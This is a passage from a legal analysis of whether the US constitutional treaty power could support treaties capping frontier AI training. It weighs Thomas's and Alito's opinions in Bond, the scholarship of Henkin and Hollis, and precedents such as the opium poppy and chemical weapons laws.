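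Thomas's earliest evidence comes from European writers on international law. Hugo Grotius, Samuel Pufendorf and Emer de Vattel all described treaties by their usual subjects, such as peace, alliances, trade and the return of captives. Dictionaries of the period did much the same, and one from 1769 defined a treaty as an agreement between nations "for peace, commerce, navigation, &c." Samuel Johnson's definition, a "compact of accommodation relating to public affairs", is less helpful to Thomas, who prefers the more detailed ones. These lists are good evidence of what treaties were normally about, but weaker evidence that other subjects were excluded. The 1769 list ends in "&c.", and Vattel wrote that there were as many classes of treaty as kinds of relations between nations.

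Vattel's list also includes promises not to fortify certain places. Such a promise may concern only a building on a country's own land. Nothing crosses a border, and the other country cares only because the fortress would threaten it. If this counts as intercourse between nations, then intercourse does not require anything to move between them, and a promise not to train a dangerous AI model at home starts to look like a traditional subject for a treaty. The comparison is weakened by the fact that governments normally build fortresses. Vattel's promise restrained the sovereign that made it, whereas an AI treaty would also restrain private companies.

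Thomas turned next to the treaties that the United States made under the Articles of Confederation, which are the part of his evidence least favorable to an AI ban. Those treaties settled borders, ended the war with Britain, arranged the repayment of French loans and defined the privileges of consuls. They changed private rights inside the United States only for foreigners or foreign property. A 1782 treaty with the Netherlands, for example, secured burial rights for Dutch people who died in America and Americans who died in Dutch territory. The closest any came to regulating Americans at home was a 1785 treaty with the Cherokee, under which a citizen who robbed or murdered an Indian would be punished as if the victim were a citizen, but that rule still protected members of the other nation. A cap on AI training would restrict what an American company does with its own chips. But the Articles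 lasted less than a decade, and Thomas cites no treaty that anyone at the time rejected because its subject was domestic. The treaties may have been limited in this way only because no foreign government yet had a reason to ask for anything else.

Thomas finds more direct statements in the debates over ratifying the Constitution. At the Virginia convention in 1788, George Mason complained that the President and the Senate could make "any treaty whatsoever", and Patrick Henry called the power destructive for the same reason. Madison replied that the power was limited and could not be used to "dismember the empire", for instance, because every use had to fit the purpose of the grant, and the object of treaties is "the regulation of intercourse with foreign nations, and is external". Hamilton similarly wrote in Federalist No. 75 that a legislature prescribes rules to its subjects, whereas treaties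 are agreements "between sovereign and sovereign".

Thomas finds Hamilton's description of treaties hard to reconcile with a power to regulate all of domestic life. The description fits the MIRI draft better, because governments promise one another to ban training and each then makes its own law. A self-executing treaty that directly ordered companies to stop training would look more like a rule for subjects, although the Supremacy Clause plainly provides for some treaties to operate as law.

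Thomas reads the lack of a list of permitted subjects as a grant of flexibility, so a treaty may cover kinds of dealings with other nations that the founders could not foresee. On his account, they did require that a treaty's subject relate to other nations.

### Hillhouse and Jefferson

The fullest statement of the limit comes from the House debate of 1796 on the Jay Treaty with Great Britain, which dealt with debts from before the Revolution and the property of British subjects. President Washington asked the House for money to carry out the treaty, and members argued for a month over whether they could refuse. Some of those who thought the House had to fund the treaty if it was constitutional said that the treaty power was too narrow to threaten the House. James Hillhouse of Connecticut said that the power could affect few of the country's laws. Laws on internal police, so far as they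 concerned only American citizens, were "wholly beyond its reach", with "no foreign nation having any interest or concern in that business". He compared a treaty on such matters to a contract in which two people try to regulate a third who never signed it.

Hillhouse's sentence is ambiguous on the point that matters for AI. He may have meant that the treaty power never reaches rules about what Americans do among themselves, and that foreign nations happen to have no stake in those rules. Or he may have meant that such rules are beyond the treaty power because no foreign nation has a stake in them, in which case a law comes within reach once another nation acquires a real interest in it. The first reading would exclude a rule about an American company's use of its own computers, while the second would not exclude it if what the company builds puts foreign countries at real risk of harm. Hillhouse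 had no reason to choose between these readings, since he could assume that domestic conduct and the lack of a foreign stake always went together.

His comparison with a contract slightly favors the second reading. Two strangers cannot bind a third person, but the United States can bind its own citizens. The contract is therefore void only if the party making the promise has no authority over the third person or the other party has no stake in the subject. Others whom Thomas cites also support a wider view. In the same debate, Representative Sedgwick included "contracts for mutual security or defence" among the uses of the power, which describes the reciprocal cap fairly well. Justice Joseph Story later wrote that treaties could serve any purpose that "the policy or interests of independent sovereigns may dictate" in their dealings with one another.

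Thomas Jefferson's 1801 manual of Senate procedure has the shortest version of the rule. A treaty must "concern the foreign nation" that is party to it, or it is a "mere nullity". Justice Thomas cites this as support for limiting the treaty power to matters of international intercourse. But "concern" is no narrower than Hillhouse's "interest", and people who reject Thomas's conclusion quote the same sentence.

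### The precedents and the narrow reading of Holland

The last step of the argument relies on earlier Supreme Court cases, which word the limit in two ways. Holmes v. Jennison (1840, on the surrender of a fugitive) and Holden v. Joy (1872) contain language limiting treaties to subjects on which nations had usually negotiated. Geofroy v. Riggs (1890, on foreigners' rights to own and inherit property), In re Ross (1891) and Asakura v. City of Seattle (1924) use looser wording, under which the power extends to all "proper subjects of negotiation". The difference could matter for a new technology. Nations have not usually negotiated about the size of computations, so the older wording would count against the first AI treaty, but would become less of an obstacle if other countries went on to make such treaties among themselves. Under the later wording, the Court would have to decide what makes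 a subject proper, and the cases offer little guidance beyond examples.

The Court did not strike down a treaty because of its subject in any of these cases, and Thomas accepts that it has never had occasion to define the limits in much detail. The passages therefore show that Justices assumed some boundary existed. Thomas adds similar later statements from Charles Evans Hughes, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and the Second Restatement, and he quotes Golove's own acknowledgment that nearly every authority has recognized general limits on subject matter. But Hughes and the Second Restatement spoke of matters of international concern, which sounds wider than intercourse. Thomas treats the two phrases as parts of a single tradition and does not say what would happen to a treaty that satisfied one but not the other.

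The obvious obstacle to Thomas's limit is Missouri v. Holland, which he confines to its facts. He points to Holmes's remarks that the birds were "only transitorily within the State" and had no permanent habitat there. On this reading, the birds were in international transit, so a treaty about them concerned intercourse between nations even though it restrained American hunters on American land. Holland would therefore not decide whether a treaty can regulate something that stays in one place.

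Thomas found support in the 1920 brief of the Solicitor General, who argues for the government in the Supreme Court. The brief defended the treaty as limited to birds that regularly migrate between the United States and Canada, and expressly left open whether a treaty could protect "game which remains permanently within the United States". So the government had not asked for the broad rule that later lawyers took from the case. A data center is more like the game that stays in the country than the birds that migrate. But the same brief described the treaty power as covering matters "in which a foreign government may have an interest", and a foreign government could have a strong interest in something that never leaves American soil. Thomas does not explain why migration, which gave Canada an interest in the birds, should be the only source of such an interest.

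Thomas's reading is a fair account of what the Court had to decide, because upholding a treaty about migrating birds does not mean upholding one about deer. It is less convincing as an account of Holmes's reasoning, because he relied on the need for the two countries to act together as well as on migration.

### Alito's test

In an opinion about a page long, Alito wrote that the treaty power covers "agreements that address matters of legitimate international concern". He considered "the heart of the Convention" valid because control of true chemical weapons is of great international concern. But he thought the Convention exceeded the treaty power to the extent that it might require the United States to punish conduct like Bond's, which the states typically regulate. Without support from the treaty, the statute was invalid as applied to her unless another power listed in the Constitution supported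 it.

Under Alito's test, a court can judge each promise in a treaty separately and does not have to decide whether the treaty as a whole is international or domestic. It can uphold the core and refuse to give effect to an outlying duty. The method suits a long and mixed agreement such as the MIRI draft, which limits enormous training runs and also restricts what a researcher may publish.

It also disadvantages the other parties, who agreed to the whole treaty. If an American court strikes out one duty, they may still regard the United States as bound by it under international law, or may say that they would never have accepted the rest without it. Swaine criticizes all the opinions in Bond for neglecting this risk. He argues that the Justices worried that the federal government would use treaties to enlarge its authority at home, but gave no comparable attention to the danger that the United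 States would violate its treaties, even though the framers had tried to reduce that danger.

Alito did not explain why Bond's conduct fell outside the treaty power. The reason may have been that no other country cared about it, or that punishing it was traditionally left to the states. Both reasons applied to a poisoned door knob, but only the second might apply to private AI development, because states ordinarily regulate what businesses do on their own premises, while other countries may care a great deal about AI. The first reason seems closer to Alito's meaning, since he began from what is of international concern. He also joined Thomas's historical sections, including the conclusion that treaties by their nature relate to intercourse between nations, so it is uncertain whether he saw any difference between Thomas's test and his own.

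### Whether the limit is right, and whether it works

Michael Ramsey accepts that treaties have a subject-matter limit but thinks Thomas drew it in the wrong place. In a blog post republished by the Tenth Amendment Center, he argues that a treaty must cover something of genuine concern to its parties. This test excludes a sham treaty with Latvia but allows new subjects, because in his view the founding-era word "treaty" meant a binding agreement between nations on whatever concerned them at the time. Otherwise, he says, there could be no treaties on outer space or air travel, or on arms control if nations had not already made treaties about it by 1789. The founders probably did not expect treaties about how a country treats its own citizens, but Ramsey considers this a failed prediction about how nations would behave. He notes that they probably also did not foresee states choosing presidential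 electors by a popular vote for particular candidates, which the Constitution allows.

The law professor Michael Rappaport, who had defended Thomas, replied on Law & Liberty that Ramsey had mistaken the rule. He argues that the subjects of old treaties illustrate a general concept of intercourse between nations, and that whether something falls under that concept is objective and does not depend on how strongly a government feels about it. He compares this to a law that let the government restrict speech only to prevent harm, under which people's hatred of certain words would not prove that the words harmed them. Similarly, one country may care how another treats its own citizens without this becoming intercourse between the two. Rappaport adds that such concerns are not new. Revolutionary France and the European monarchies fought over each other's form of government, and Madison still described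 the treaty power as limited. Rappaport calls his view tentative and says he would reconsider it if treaties of the period pointed the other way.

Ramsey's criticism applies less to Thomas than to anyone who would fix the list of treaty subjects as of 1789, since Thomas allows for forms of intercourse that nobody foresaw. Rappaport's point about mere concern is a good one, because a government can take an interest in almost anything, but it is not a strong objection to an AI treaty. If China objected to an American training run, it would be because the resulting system might injure people in China. In Rappaport's analogy, that is a claim of harm, not offense. If the claim is true, the subject seems closer to arms control than to human rights.

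Others deny that the founders wanted any such limit. Ford and Simmons, in *The Treaty Problem* (2019), argue that the founders protected the states by making treaties hard to approve. They emphasize that breaking a treaty gave the other side a lawful reason for war, which earlier scholars had mostly overlooked. In a collection of 350 public justifications for war issued between 1492 and 1945, about half cited a broken treaty. Madison and others feared that one disobedient state could drag the whole country into a war, so they wanted a treaty power strong enough to control the states. They also wanted a demanding approval process, because the President and the Senate would be making dangerous commitments.

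This explains very well why treaties prevail over state law, but says less about what subjects they may cover. A country can require its states to obey every valid treaty and still hold that some subjects are unfit for one, so the danger of war is compatible with Thomas's limit. Ford and Simmons's better evidence on this point is that the framers chose not to list subjects, and that Edmund Randolph told the Virginia convention that the possible subjects were "incapable of definition". But Thomas also quotes Randolph, to show that the framers wanted flexibility within the field of foreign intercourse. Saikrishna Prakash's *The Boundless Treaty Power Within a Bounded Constitution* is more telling, since he would like treaties to have subject-matter limits but reluctantly finds none in the original Constitution. On his view, the United States could make a treaty with Panama about neighborhood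 watches if the Senate unwisely agreed. Hollis, by contrast, thinks that text, history, precedent and structure together support some version of the limit.

Ford and Simmons also doubt that judges could apply the test. Suppose a local company makes a harsh pesticide and sells it only within one state. One judge might call this domestic, while another might call it international because the poison runs into rivers and kills ocean life. Ford and Simmons complain that none of the Justices in Bond offered a way to decide. Thomas concedes that the distinction "may not be obvious in all cases", but he replies that difficulty in drawing a line is no reason to ignore a constitutional limit. He is right that courts enforce many vague limits. The pesticide example is still a problem for him, because the answer depends on whether a judge looks at where the activity takes place or where the harm goes,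 and Thomas doesn't say which to use.

Ford and Simmons would have courts ask whether a treaty is genuine, rather than test its subject matter. A genuine treaty places obligations on both sides and gives each something of value. They cite Jefferson's statement that a treaty must concern the foreign nation. Their position is closer to Ramsey's than they suggest, because under either, a treaty would be void if the foreign party had no real stake in it.

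Advocacy groups attacked Thomas's opinion for its consequences. Human Rights First's *The Supreme Court Issues Its Decision in Bond*, following Golove and the law professor Martin Lederman, warned that his reasoning would prevent American treaties on the environment, health, terrorism and kidnapping. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *The Supreme Court Deals Radical Conservatives a Foreign-Policy Setback* called his limit broader than the Bricker Amendment because his limit would directly restrain negotiators. That comparison is fair, at least for the version of the amendment that dealt only with a treaty's domestic effect. Human Rights First's warning goes further than Thomas did. Disease, pollution and terrorists all cross borders, and he never said that a treaty about them would be invalid. The warning is reasonable only if later judges read "intercourse" as narrowly as some of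 his historical examples suggest.

### The four model treaties under each test

The reciprocal cap would probably satisfy Thomas. Its defenders could describe it as a mutual security agreement between rivals, in which each side gives up something that threatens the other and foreign inspectors would have to enter American facilities to check compliance. These are all dealings between nations. The company in Texas would answer that every treaty Thomas cites from the 1780s left Americans free to use their own property among themselves, and that Hillhouse placed a rule for citizens alone beyond the treaty power. This argument is serious if Thomas's examples define the power, but his remarks about flexibility suggest that they only illustrate it, which would weaken the argument.

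Alito's test is easier for the reciprocal cap to meet. If the control of chemical weapons is a proper subject for a treaty, the control of AI systems that other governments regard as comparably dangerous should be one too. The company's best reply is that chemical weapons killed up to 100,000 people in the First World War before nations agreed to prohibit them, whereas the worst harms from AI are still predictions. But Alito referred to concern and did not require proof of past injury.

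The exclusive project's joint laboratory is plainly a matter of intercourse, since several nations would run it together. It is less certain that closing private laboratories is one too. Under Thomas's test, the government could argue that a treaty relating to intercourse may also reach some local matters, a possibility he left open as disputed. Under Alito's test, the ban on private laboratories would need its own justification, and the company would argue that other nations care whether American training is safe, not who owns the computers. The government would then have to show that private firms could not do the same work safely under inspection, or that the partner nations would not trust them to.

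The wide ban shows how much the two tests differ. Thomas asked whether a treaty relates to international intercourse. His test seems to apply to the agreement as a whole, so restrictions on a graduate student might survive as part of a larger bargain. They might also fail if a judge considered the student's experiment on its own and found it purely domestic. Alito would probably assess each duty separately and uphold the limit on large runs. The student would argue that a small experiment on a university's chips, like Bond's poisoning of a door knob, is too local for the treaty power to reach.

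That comparison helps the student less than it first appears to. The chemicals on Haynes's mailbox will never become a weapon of war, but a small training run can become more dangerous as methods improve. If the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite is right, a run that is harmless today could match a forbidden one within a few years, and other nations would then have a real interest in it. Their interest is harder to establish for a run that is still far behind the frontier, or for a paper that makes training slightly cheaper, so Alito's test would give the student the best chance in those cases.

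Neither Justice's test clearly excludes the nominal treaty, although it looks like the easiest one to reject because it has the structure that Hillhouse and Jefferson ridiculed. The partner has no AI industry to restrain and learns nothing about the American one, but the treaty covers the same subject as the reciprocal cap. If frontier training is a matter of legitimate international concern when China is the partner, Alito's words seem to cover it when the partner is a country without a single large data center. A judge who wanted to strike the treaty down would have to give some weight to the word "legitimate", or consider the dealings between the two parties as well as the topic. Thomas's word, "intercourse", better supports the second approach because it refers to what nations do with one another. But he doesn't say how to judge a treaty on a suitable subject in which one side has nothing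 at stake.

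## Tests based on what nations negotiate about

Some lawyers agree with Thomas and Alito that a treaty must concern something international, but would look to the conduct of governments to decide what counts. If other nations have bargained with the United States over AI training, AI training is probably an international matter under this approach, wherever the computers are. This position lies between the broad view and Thomas's because it keeps a subject-matter limit without requiring judges to decide in the abstract which subjects are domestic.

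### Hughes and the Second Restatement

Charles Evans Hughes, a former Secretary of State who became Chief Justice in 1930, gave the standard statement of the limit in remarks to the American Society of International Law in 1929. He said that the treaty power exists to deal with foreign nations about "matters of international concern", and that on such matters the nation could make any agreement the Constitution did not expressly forbid. He added that there might be grounds for implying a limit if the government used treaties to control matters that normally belonged to the states, because the power was not meant "to make laws for the people of the United States in their internal concerns".

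The company in Texas could quote that last phrase with some effect, but Hughes did not prepare it as a statement of doctrine. Henkin, in *The Constitution, Treaties, and International Human Rights* (1968), describes the remarks as extemporaneous and perhaps impromptu. The year before, Hughes had led the American delegation to a conference of American states in Havana, which produced a code of private international law, the rules that decide which country's law governs a dispute with links to several countries. The United States would not join the code, and Hughes explained at the time that a country with forty-eight states and a federal government of limited powers could not do so. Henkin thinks this explanation failed to take full account of Missouri v. Holland, decided eight years earlier. In the later remarks, Hughes defended the same refusal by talking about international concern.

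In the 1929 discussion Hughes also conceded that a once entirely local subject could become so closely related to international matters that international regulation would not succeed unless it covered the local part too. This concession helps defenders of an AI treaty, because the case for a compute cap is similar. A limit on dangerous training would achieve little if it left out the private data centers where the training happens. Hughes had doubts about treaties that merely made the laws of different countries uniform. The reciprocal cap imposes one rule on all parties, but each party wants the others to obey it because their training might endanger its own people.

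The Second Restatement (1965) turned the idea into a rule. Under section 117, as Hollis quotes it, the United States may make an international agreement if "the matter is of international concern". By 1968, according to Henkin, law students were learning that a treaty outside this limit would be invalid, though there was less agreement about what the limit meant. By then, Hughes's original example of a subject that might lie outside the treaty power was no longer a problem, less than forty years after he gave it. The United States had joined the Hague Conference on Private International Law, and Henkin was confident that a treaty on uniform rules for conflicts between the laws of different nations would be valid.

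### Henkin's test

In *The Treaty Makers and the Law Makers*, Henkin (1959), a law professor who had spent ten years in the State Department, had already proposed a very broad version of the test. He accepted that a treaty must deal with a matter of international concern, and added that any such matter is open to a treaty. On his account, the framers did not define the proper subjects of treaties because nations negotiated about things that concerned them, and nobody imagined that they would make treaties about anything else.

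Henkin denied that such a treaty takes a subject away from the states. The states hold such a subject only "defeasibly", until the federal government asserts an international interest in it. He compared this to war. Once Congress has declared war, it may regulate any citizen's most local activities because they affect the war, and nobody says that it has taken these activities from the states. By the same reasoning, Texas's authority over what a company does with its chips would always have been subject to the possibility that other nations would come to care about it.

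He also rejected the idea that a treaty may govern only how a nation treats foreigners. International agreements, like private contracts, "may be parallel as well as reciprocal". In a reciprocal treaty, each country gives something to the other country or its people, as when two countries let each other's merchants do business. In a parallel treaty, each country promises to do something in its own territory and to its own people in return for a similar promise. The United States had already made parallel promises about limits on some taxes on its own citizens, common safety standards for its own ships, narcotics, and labor conditions. It had also sought an atomic energy agreement that would have strictly controlled activities inside the country. By these definitions, the reciprocal cap is a parallel treaty, despite its name.

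In Henkin's account, the United States makes parallel promises mainly to get other countries to observe some standard and to gain the right to complain if they don't. In exchange, it accepts the same standard at home and lets other countries complain about its own conduct.

This argument fits the reciprocal cap for much the same reason that Golove's distinction between what a government wants and what it promises does. American companies carry out the largest American training runs, so a promise to China that exempted them would be worth little. A ban on the company in Texas is then part of what the United States concedes. The argument is weaker where American officials would have wanted the domestic rule anyway, because then they concede nothing by agreeing to it.

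Henkin still needed a way to tell which subjects are of international concern. He thought nobody could define or list them, since they change with the relations between nations. He wrote that the fact "that nations are concerned, negotiate and agree is the best test", and asked whether there was any other. He anticipated the reply that some of his examples, such as shipping rules, were international by nature in a way that labor standards were not. He thought this was a matter of perspective and degree, since high labor standards, if all of America's trading rivals adopted them, would affect American trade far more than any rule about ships.

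In his 1968 article, Henkin used the same approach against the old dictum that treaties may cover only what nations have "usually" negotiated about. He pointed out that the "subject" of a treaty might mean the thing it deals with, the duties it creates, or the purpose it serves. A compute cap is new only in the first sense, since nations have often accepted limits on dangerous technology and have always made treaties for their security. Henkin rejected the dictum in any case, because he saw no reason to bar the United States from negotiating about new subjects, as it had already done in the Charter of the United Nations and the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. He also argued that a matter can be of both domestic and international concern, and that a domestic matter becomes an international one "if nations do, in fact, decide to bargain about it".

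The test has a weaker basis than its acceptance by the Second Restatement might suggest. In a footnote to the 1959 article, Henkin admitted that lawyers had assumed, "perhaps too lightly", that the Constitution requires international concern. Nobody had examined the reasons for the assumption, and no case had tested it. International law may well allow nations to agree on anything, and if so, it isn't obvious why the Constitution should be stricter. Henkin suggested that people might have seen the requirement as an extra safeguard against abuse, and he adopted it for the rest of his article without trying to prove it. His own Third Restatement later dropped the requirement. Thomas's history in Bond can be read as a belated attempt to examine the reasons for it.

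### Hollis's four stages

Hollis defends the requirement against the Third Restatement and thinks it holds whether or not the states' reserved powers also limit treaties. His account of how it works is close to Henkin's but has more steps. He calls the test "intersubjective", meaning that a subject is international when the people who have to act on a treaty share the belief that it is.

Hollis looks for this shared belief at four stages, and a treaty that fails at one does not reach the next. Governments show it when they make a treaty, since they would not negotiate about a subject they thought unfit for international regulation. The President and the Senate show it when they ratify the treaty, and the Senate can attach reservations or understandings to narrow what the United States accepts. If the treaty needs a statute, Congress must share the belief to implement it. Finally, when someone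 tries to apply the treaty to a particular case, officials and courts must think the case falls within the international concern that led to the treaty.

The beliefs can change, and the scope of the treaty power changes with them. Hollis gives the example of human rights, which governments once thought unsuitable for treaties and now negotiate about regularly. Conversely, the United States once made many treaties with Native American tribes but no longer considers relations with them a suitable subject for treaties.

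Henkin reports an episode closer to AI. For some years after Missouri v. Holland, American negotiators said the United States could not agree to regulate arms manufacturing because it was local and belonged to the states. The State Department officially gave up this position in 1932. Neither the factories nor the Constitution's text had changed in any relevant way, but officials had come to accept that they could negotiate about private domestic production. Their objection had been about the states' reserved powers, not international concern, so the episode illustrates Hollis's process better than his exact test.

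Hollis says he disagrees with Thomas and Alito because they treat the line between domestic and international matters as fixed and objective. On Thomas's view, whether a limit on private training counts as intercourse between nations does not depend on what the Senate believes, and a Senate that wrongly believes it counts has consented to a void treaty. Hollis thinks the answer depends entirely on the beliefs of those involved.

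This contrast is a little too sharp, because Thomas allowed that treaties may cover dealings nobody foresaw in 1789, and Alito did not say that international concern never changes. They could all agree that AI training was a domestic matter in 1990 and is an international one now. They differ on whether that would be because AI became dangerous to other countries or because governments came to believe it had.

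### The charge of circularity

The obvious objection to both Henkin and Hollis is that every treaty is an agreement between nations, so if agreement proves international concern, no treaty can fail the test. A reader commenting on Hollis's blog summary of his article thought this point settled the matter: "If there is a treaty, it IS of international concern, period."

Henkin, unlike Prakash, says the treaty power has a limit. But if Panama asked for Prakash's hypothetical treaty about neighborhood watches and the United States agreed, the treaty would seem to meet Henkin's best test, so he would allow it, as Prakash would. He would exclude a sham treaty that a friendly government signs only to help the President change American law. Otherwise, he finds it hard to imagine nations making a treaty on something that does not concern them, and he concedes that the limit "may be largely academic".

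One could defend Henkin with his own comparison to war. If Congress declares war, courts don't ask whether the danger justified it, because the Constitution leaves that judgment to Congress. It may likewise leave the President and the Senate to judge whether a matter is of international concern, in which case they could violate that limit and no court could correct them. This position is coherent, but under it the company in Texas couldn't rely on the limit in court.

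Hollis has a better reply. Passing one stage does not guarantee success at the next, because an agreement can be valid while a particular use of it is not. He cites Bond, in which no Justice doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with an international matter, but all nine refused to let prosecutors use its implementing statute against Carol Anne Bond. On his reading, they saw that her conduct was not part of the concern that had produced the treaty.

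*Bond* supports this reply less well than Hollis suggests. As *Federalism, Treaty Implementation, and Political Process* explains, the majority relied on a presumption about the meaning of federal statutes, which Congress can overcome by writing more clearly. If Congress had plainly made every poisoning a federal crime, the six Justices in the majority would have had to face the question they avoided, and nobody knows how they would have answered it. Scalia's argument about Congress's powers did not depend on whether Bond's conduct was of international concern. Alito's opinion fits Hollis's account best, but he wrote only for himself.

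A deeper difficulty is what a judge should ask at the last stage. By the time the company in Texas sues, the other governments, the President and the Senate will have agreed to the ban, and Congress will probably have passed a statute. If the judge asks whether they shared a belief that private AI training is an international matter, the answer is yes, and the test is circular again. If she asks whether she believes it herself, she will need reasons other than their agreement. She might follow *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power*, which proposes that courts ask how international a problem the law tries to solve, rather than what the law's subject is. But that would be the kind of objective standard Hollis wants to do without.

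The same problem can arise at the implementing stage. *Congress's Limited Power to Enforce Treaties (2015)* rejects Scalia's claim that Congress has no general power to enforce treaties, but finds his fear of unlimited federal power partly justified if courts largely defer to Congress about what a treaty requires. If a court treats Congress's belief about those requirements as conclusive, Congress is limited at this stage only if it chooses to be.

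Hollis also infers rather quickly that senators who consent to a treaty believe its subject is international. A senator might vote for an AI treaty because she wants to close American laboratories and doesn't much care what China does. Her vote would count toward ratification, but it would not show that she holds that belief.

Hollis's reply answers the claim that his test excludes nothing. Many treaties fail before anyone signs them, and these failures leave no court cases. The reply also gives judges some reason to reject an application that the parties never had in mind, but it does not give them a ground for striking down a treaty that every other branch supports, which the company in Texas would need. Hollis calls for more research on how well officials form shared beliefs about the treaty power. For now, his account works better as a description of how treaties get stopped than as a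 rule for judges to apply.

### The reciprocal cap at each stage

The reciprocal cap would pass the making stage once the United States, China and the other parties agreed on a text that covers private companies as well as governments. Each party would have accepted a burdensome limit and foreign inspectors, which is good evidence that it thought the subject was international. But American negotiators couldn't use the test to learn beforehand whether they have the power to make the treaty, because the treaty would pass only once the parties had agreed on it.

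If all 100 senators were present, 67 would have to consent to ratification. They could add an understanding that the cap does not restrict the use of finished models, or a reservation that rejects a duty under the treaty. A reservation changes what the United States has promised, so the other parties might refuse to accept it.

The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council make amendments, such as lowering the cap from 1e24 to 1e22 FLOP. The Senate would have agreed that very large training runs concern other nations, but it would have expressed no view on runs a hundred times smaller. On Hollis's account, the shared belief that supported the original cap might not support the new one. The Senate could avoid this problem by consenting only on condition that it votes on large changes.

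The House would vote on any statute implementing the treaty. Without such a statute, a treaty that was not self-executing would leave a company free to go ahead with a training run. If Congress went further than the treaty, for example by banning the sale of models that companies had already trained lawfully, the treaty would not support the extra ban, and Congress would have to rely on its other powers.

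The company's planned run is exactly what the parties meant to prevent, so the ban would almost certainly survive the applying stage. A harder case would be a group of hospitals that used 2e24 FLOP to train a model on medical scans. There might be no foreign government that felt threatened by it, just as none felt threatened by what Bond did. In Bond, though, Roberts could read the statute narrowly because people do not ordinarily call a few irritating chemicals on a door knob a chemical weapon. A numerical cap is precise, which makes it easier to verify but leaves courts much less room for interpretation, because 2e24 is above 1e24 whoever does the training. Unless the hospitals obtained an exemption, a judge who wanted to spare them would probably have to hold the ban unconstitutional as applied to them.

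### The other model treaties

The exclusive project would probably pass both Henkin's test and Hollis's. If the partner governments insisted on closing private laboratories before they would share their own work, Henkin would count the closures as part of the bargain. The greatest risk would be in the Senate. Some senators might agree that AI is an international danger but consider the ownership of American laboratories a domestic matter, and 34 of them could block the treaty.

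The wide ban is also valid as a whole if nations actually bargained over small training runs and research. It is the most vulnerable when applied to a particular case, because a judge who followed Hollis could uphold the treaty and still dismiss the prosecution of a graduate student for a minor experiment. Dismissal would be harder if the treaty expressly named experiments of that size, since the parties would then have agreed that such experiments were of international concern.

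The nominal treaty is the hardest case for both tests. It meets Henkin's best test, which requires only that two governments have negotiated and agreed, although his exception for shams would apply if the partner agreed only as a favor to the President. Under Hollis's test, the treaty passes the making and ratifying stages but would probably fail at the implementing stage. If it is self-executing and skips that stage, the company would have to persuade a judge to look behind the two governments' agreement.

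## Earlier treaties that restrict private conduct at home

The United States has promised other countries several times that it would restrict what Americans do on American soil. These promises are good practical evidence for Henkin's view that a treaty may have countries regulate their own people in parallel. They are weaker as legal precedent, because most never reached a court, and the people who did go to court often accepted that the treaty itself was valid.

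### Opium poppies

The narcotics treaties led to the court case most like a suit by the company in Texas. Under the International Opium Convention of 1912, the parties had to pass "efficacious laws or regulations" to control the production and distribution of raw opium. A 1931 convention limited the manufacture of narcotics to the amounts needed for medicine and science. For many years the United States could meet these duties without regulating farmers, because it imported all its opium. The Senate Finance Committee's *Discharging More Effectively the Obligations of the United States Under Certain Treaties* (1942) noted that existing drug laws gave the federal government no control over poppy growing.

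The Second World War made that gap important. Bakers had bought their poppy seed from Europe, and when the war cut off the supply, the price rose from 7 cents a pound to 50 cents or more. California farmers began to plant the blue-seeded poppy, the same species that yields opium. *How the Cultivation Began and Ended* (1950), a history on the website of the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), reports that California gave a permit to any grower of good moral character, while federal narcotics officers tried to talk the growers out of it. In December 1942 Congress passed the Opium Poppy Control Act, which banned growing the plant without a federal license. The Act allowed licenses only for medical and scientific supplies of opium, so nobody could get one for poppy seed.

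Some growers planted again in the fall of 1943 anyway. In May 1944, federal officers arrested seven of them and posted notices of seizure on 575 acres. Several growers sued to save their crops, arguing that the seeds were food, that they grew and sold them entirely within California, and that the Tenth Amendment left farm regulation to the states. According to UNODC, the government based its defense squarely on the treaty power.

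In *Stutz v. Bureau of Narcotics* (1944), a three-judge federal district court in the Northern District of California unanimously upheld the Act. The court reasoned that the United States had properly bound itself to control raw opium, and that Congress could choose any means rationally connected to that duty. Neither convention required controls on growing poppies, but the court concluded that Congress could reasonably have decided to begin with the plant, because poppies are easy to grow, their opium is simple to extract, and a grower can hide an illegal purpose behind a legal one.

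Much of this reasoning would help the government defend an AI treaty. The growers had an innocent purpose, as hospitals training a model on medical scans would, and the court still let Congress ban the activity because others could misuse what it produced. The ruling is even more useful for defending the wide ban. If a treaty limited only large training runs, Congress might argue under *Stutz* that it could also restrict small runs or research on efficient training, because they produce the capability the treaty is meant to control. But the Act exempted people who grew opium poppies as ornaments in private flower gardens, so an AI statute without a similar exemption for students and hobbyists would be harsher than the one the court upheld.

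*Stutz* is much less helpful on whether AI training is a proper subject for a treaty. The judges wrote that the power of the United States to make treaties on habit-forming drugs "is not questioned", so they did not need to say what makes a subject proper. The drug trade was also plainly international. Finally, the decision comes from a trial-level court. The growers could have appealed directly to the Supreme Court but instead asked for permission to destroy their poppies.

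### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States joined in 1975, imposes a duty that applies more directly to private people. Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons anywhere in its territory. Congress did not pass a criminal statute to carry out this duty until the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which the President signed in 1990. Under the Act, a person who makes or keeps a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. No court appears to have held that the convention's subject lies outside the treaty power.

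The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of routine inspection, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program while it was a party. A lack of inspection would therefore not by itself prove that the nominal treaty is a sham. But the convention had other marks of a real bargain. Its parties included rivals that could make the weapons, and each had good reason to want the others to give them up. A country with no frontier AI developers has much less to give up under an AI ban.

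The Chemical Weapons Convention spells out the duty to regulate private conduct in more detail. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids governments to do, and to pass criminal laws enforcing that prohibition. International inspectors may also visit private chemical plants. Congress carried out these duties in the 1998 statute that prosecutors later used against Carol Anne Bond. In 2012, a federal appeals court upheld her conviction, reasoning that a treaty on chemical weapons was at the core of the treaty power. The Supreme Court later reversed that judgment based on its reading of the statute, and did not reject the appeals court's conclusion about the convention's subject.

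The wording of Article VII would suit an AI treaty well, and the MIRI draft uses much the same method. The company in Texas could not object merely because the treaty requires the United States to regulate private firms, since the Senate has already consented to treaties that do so.

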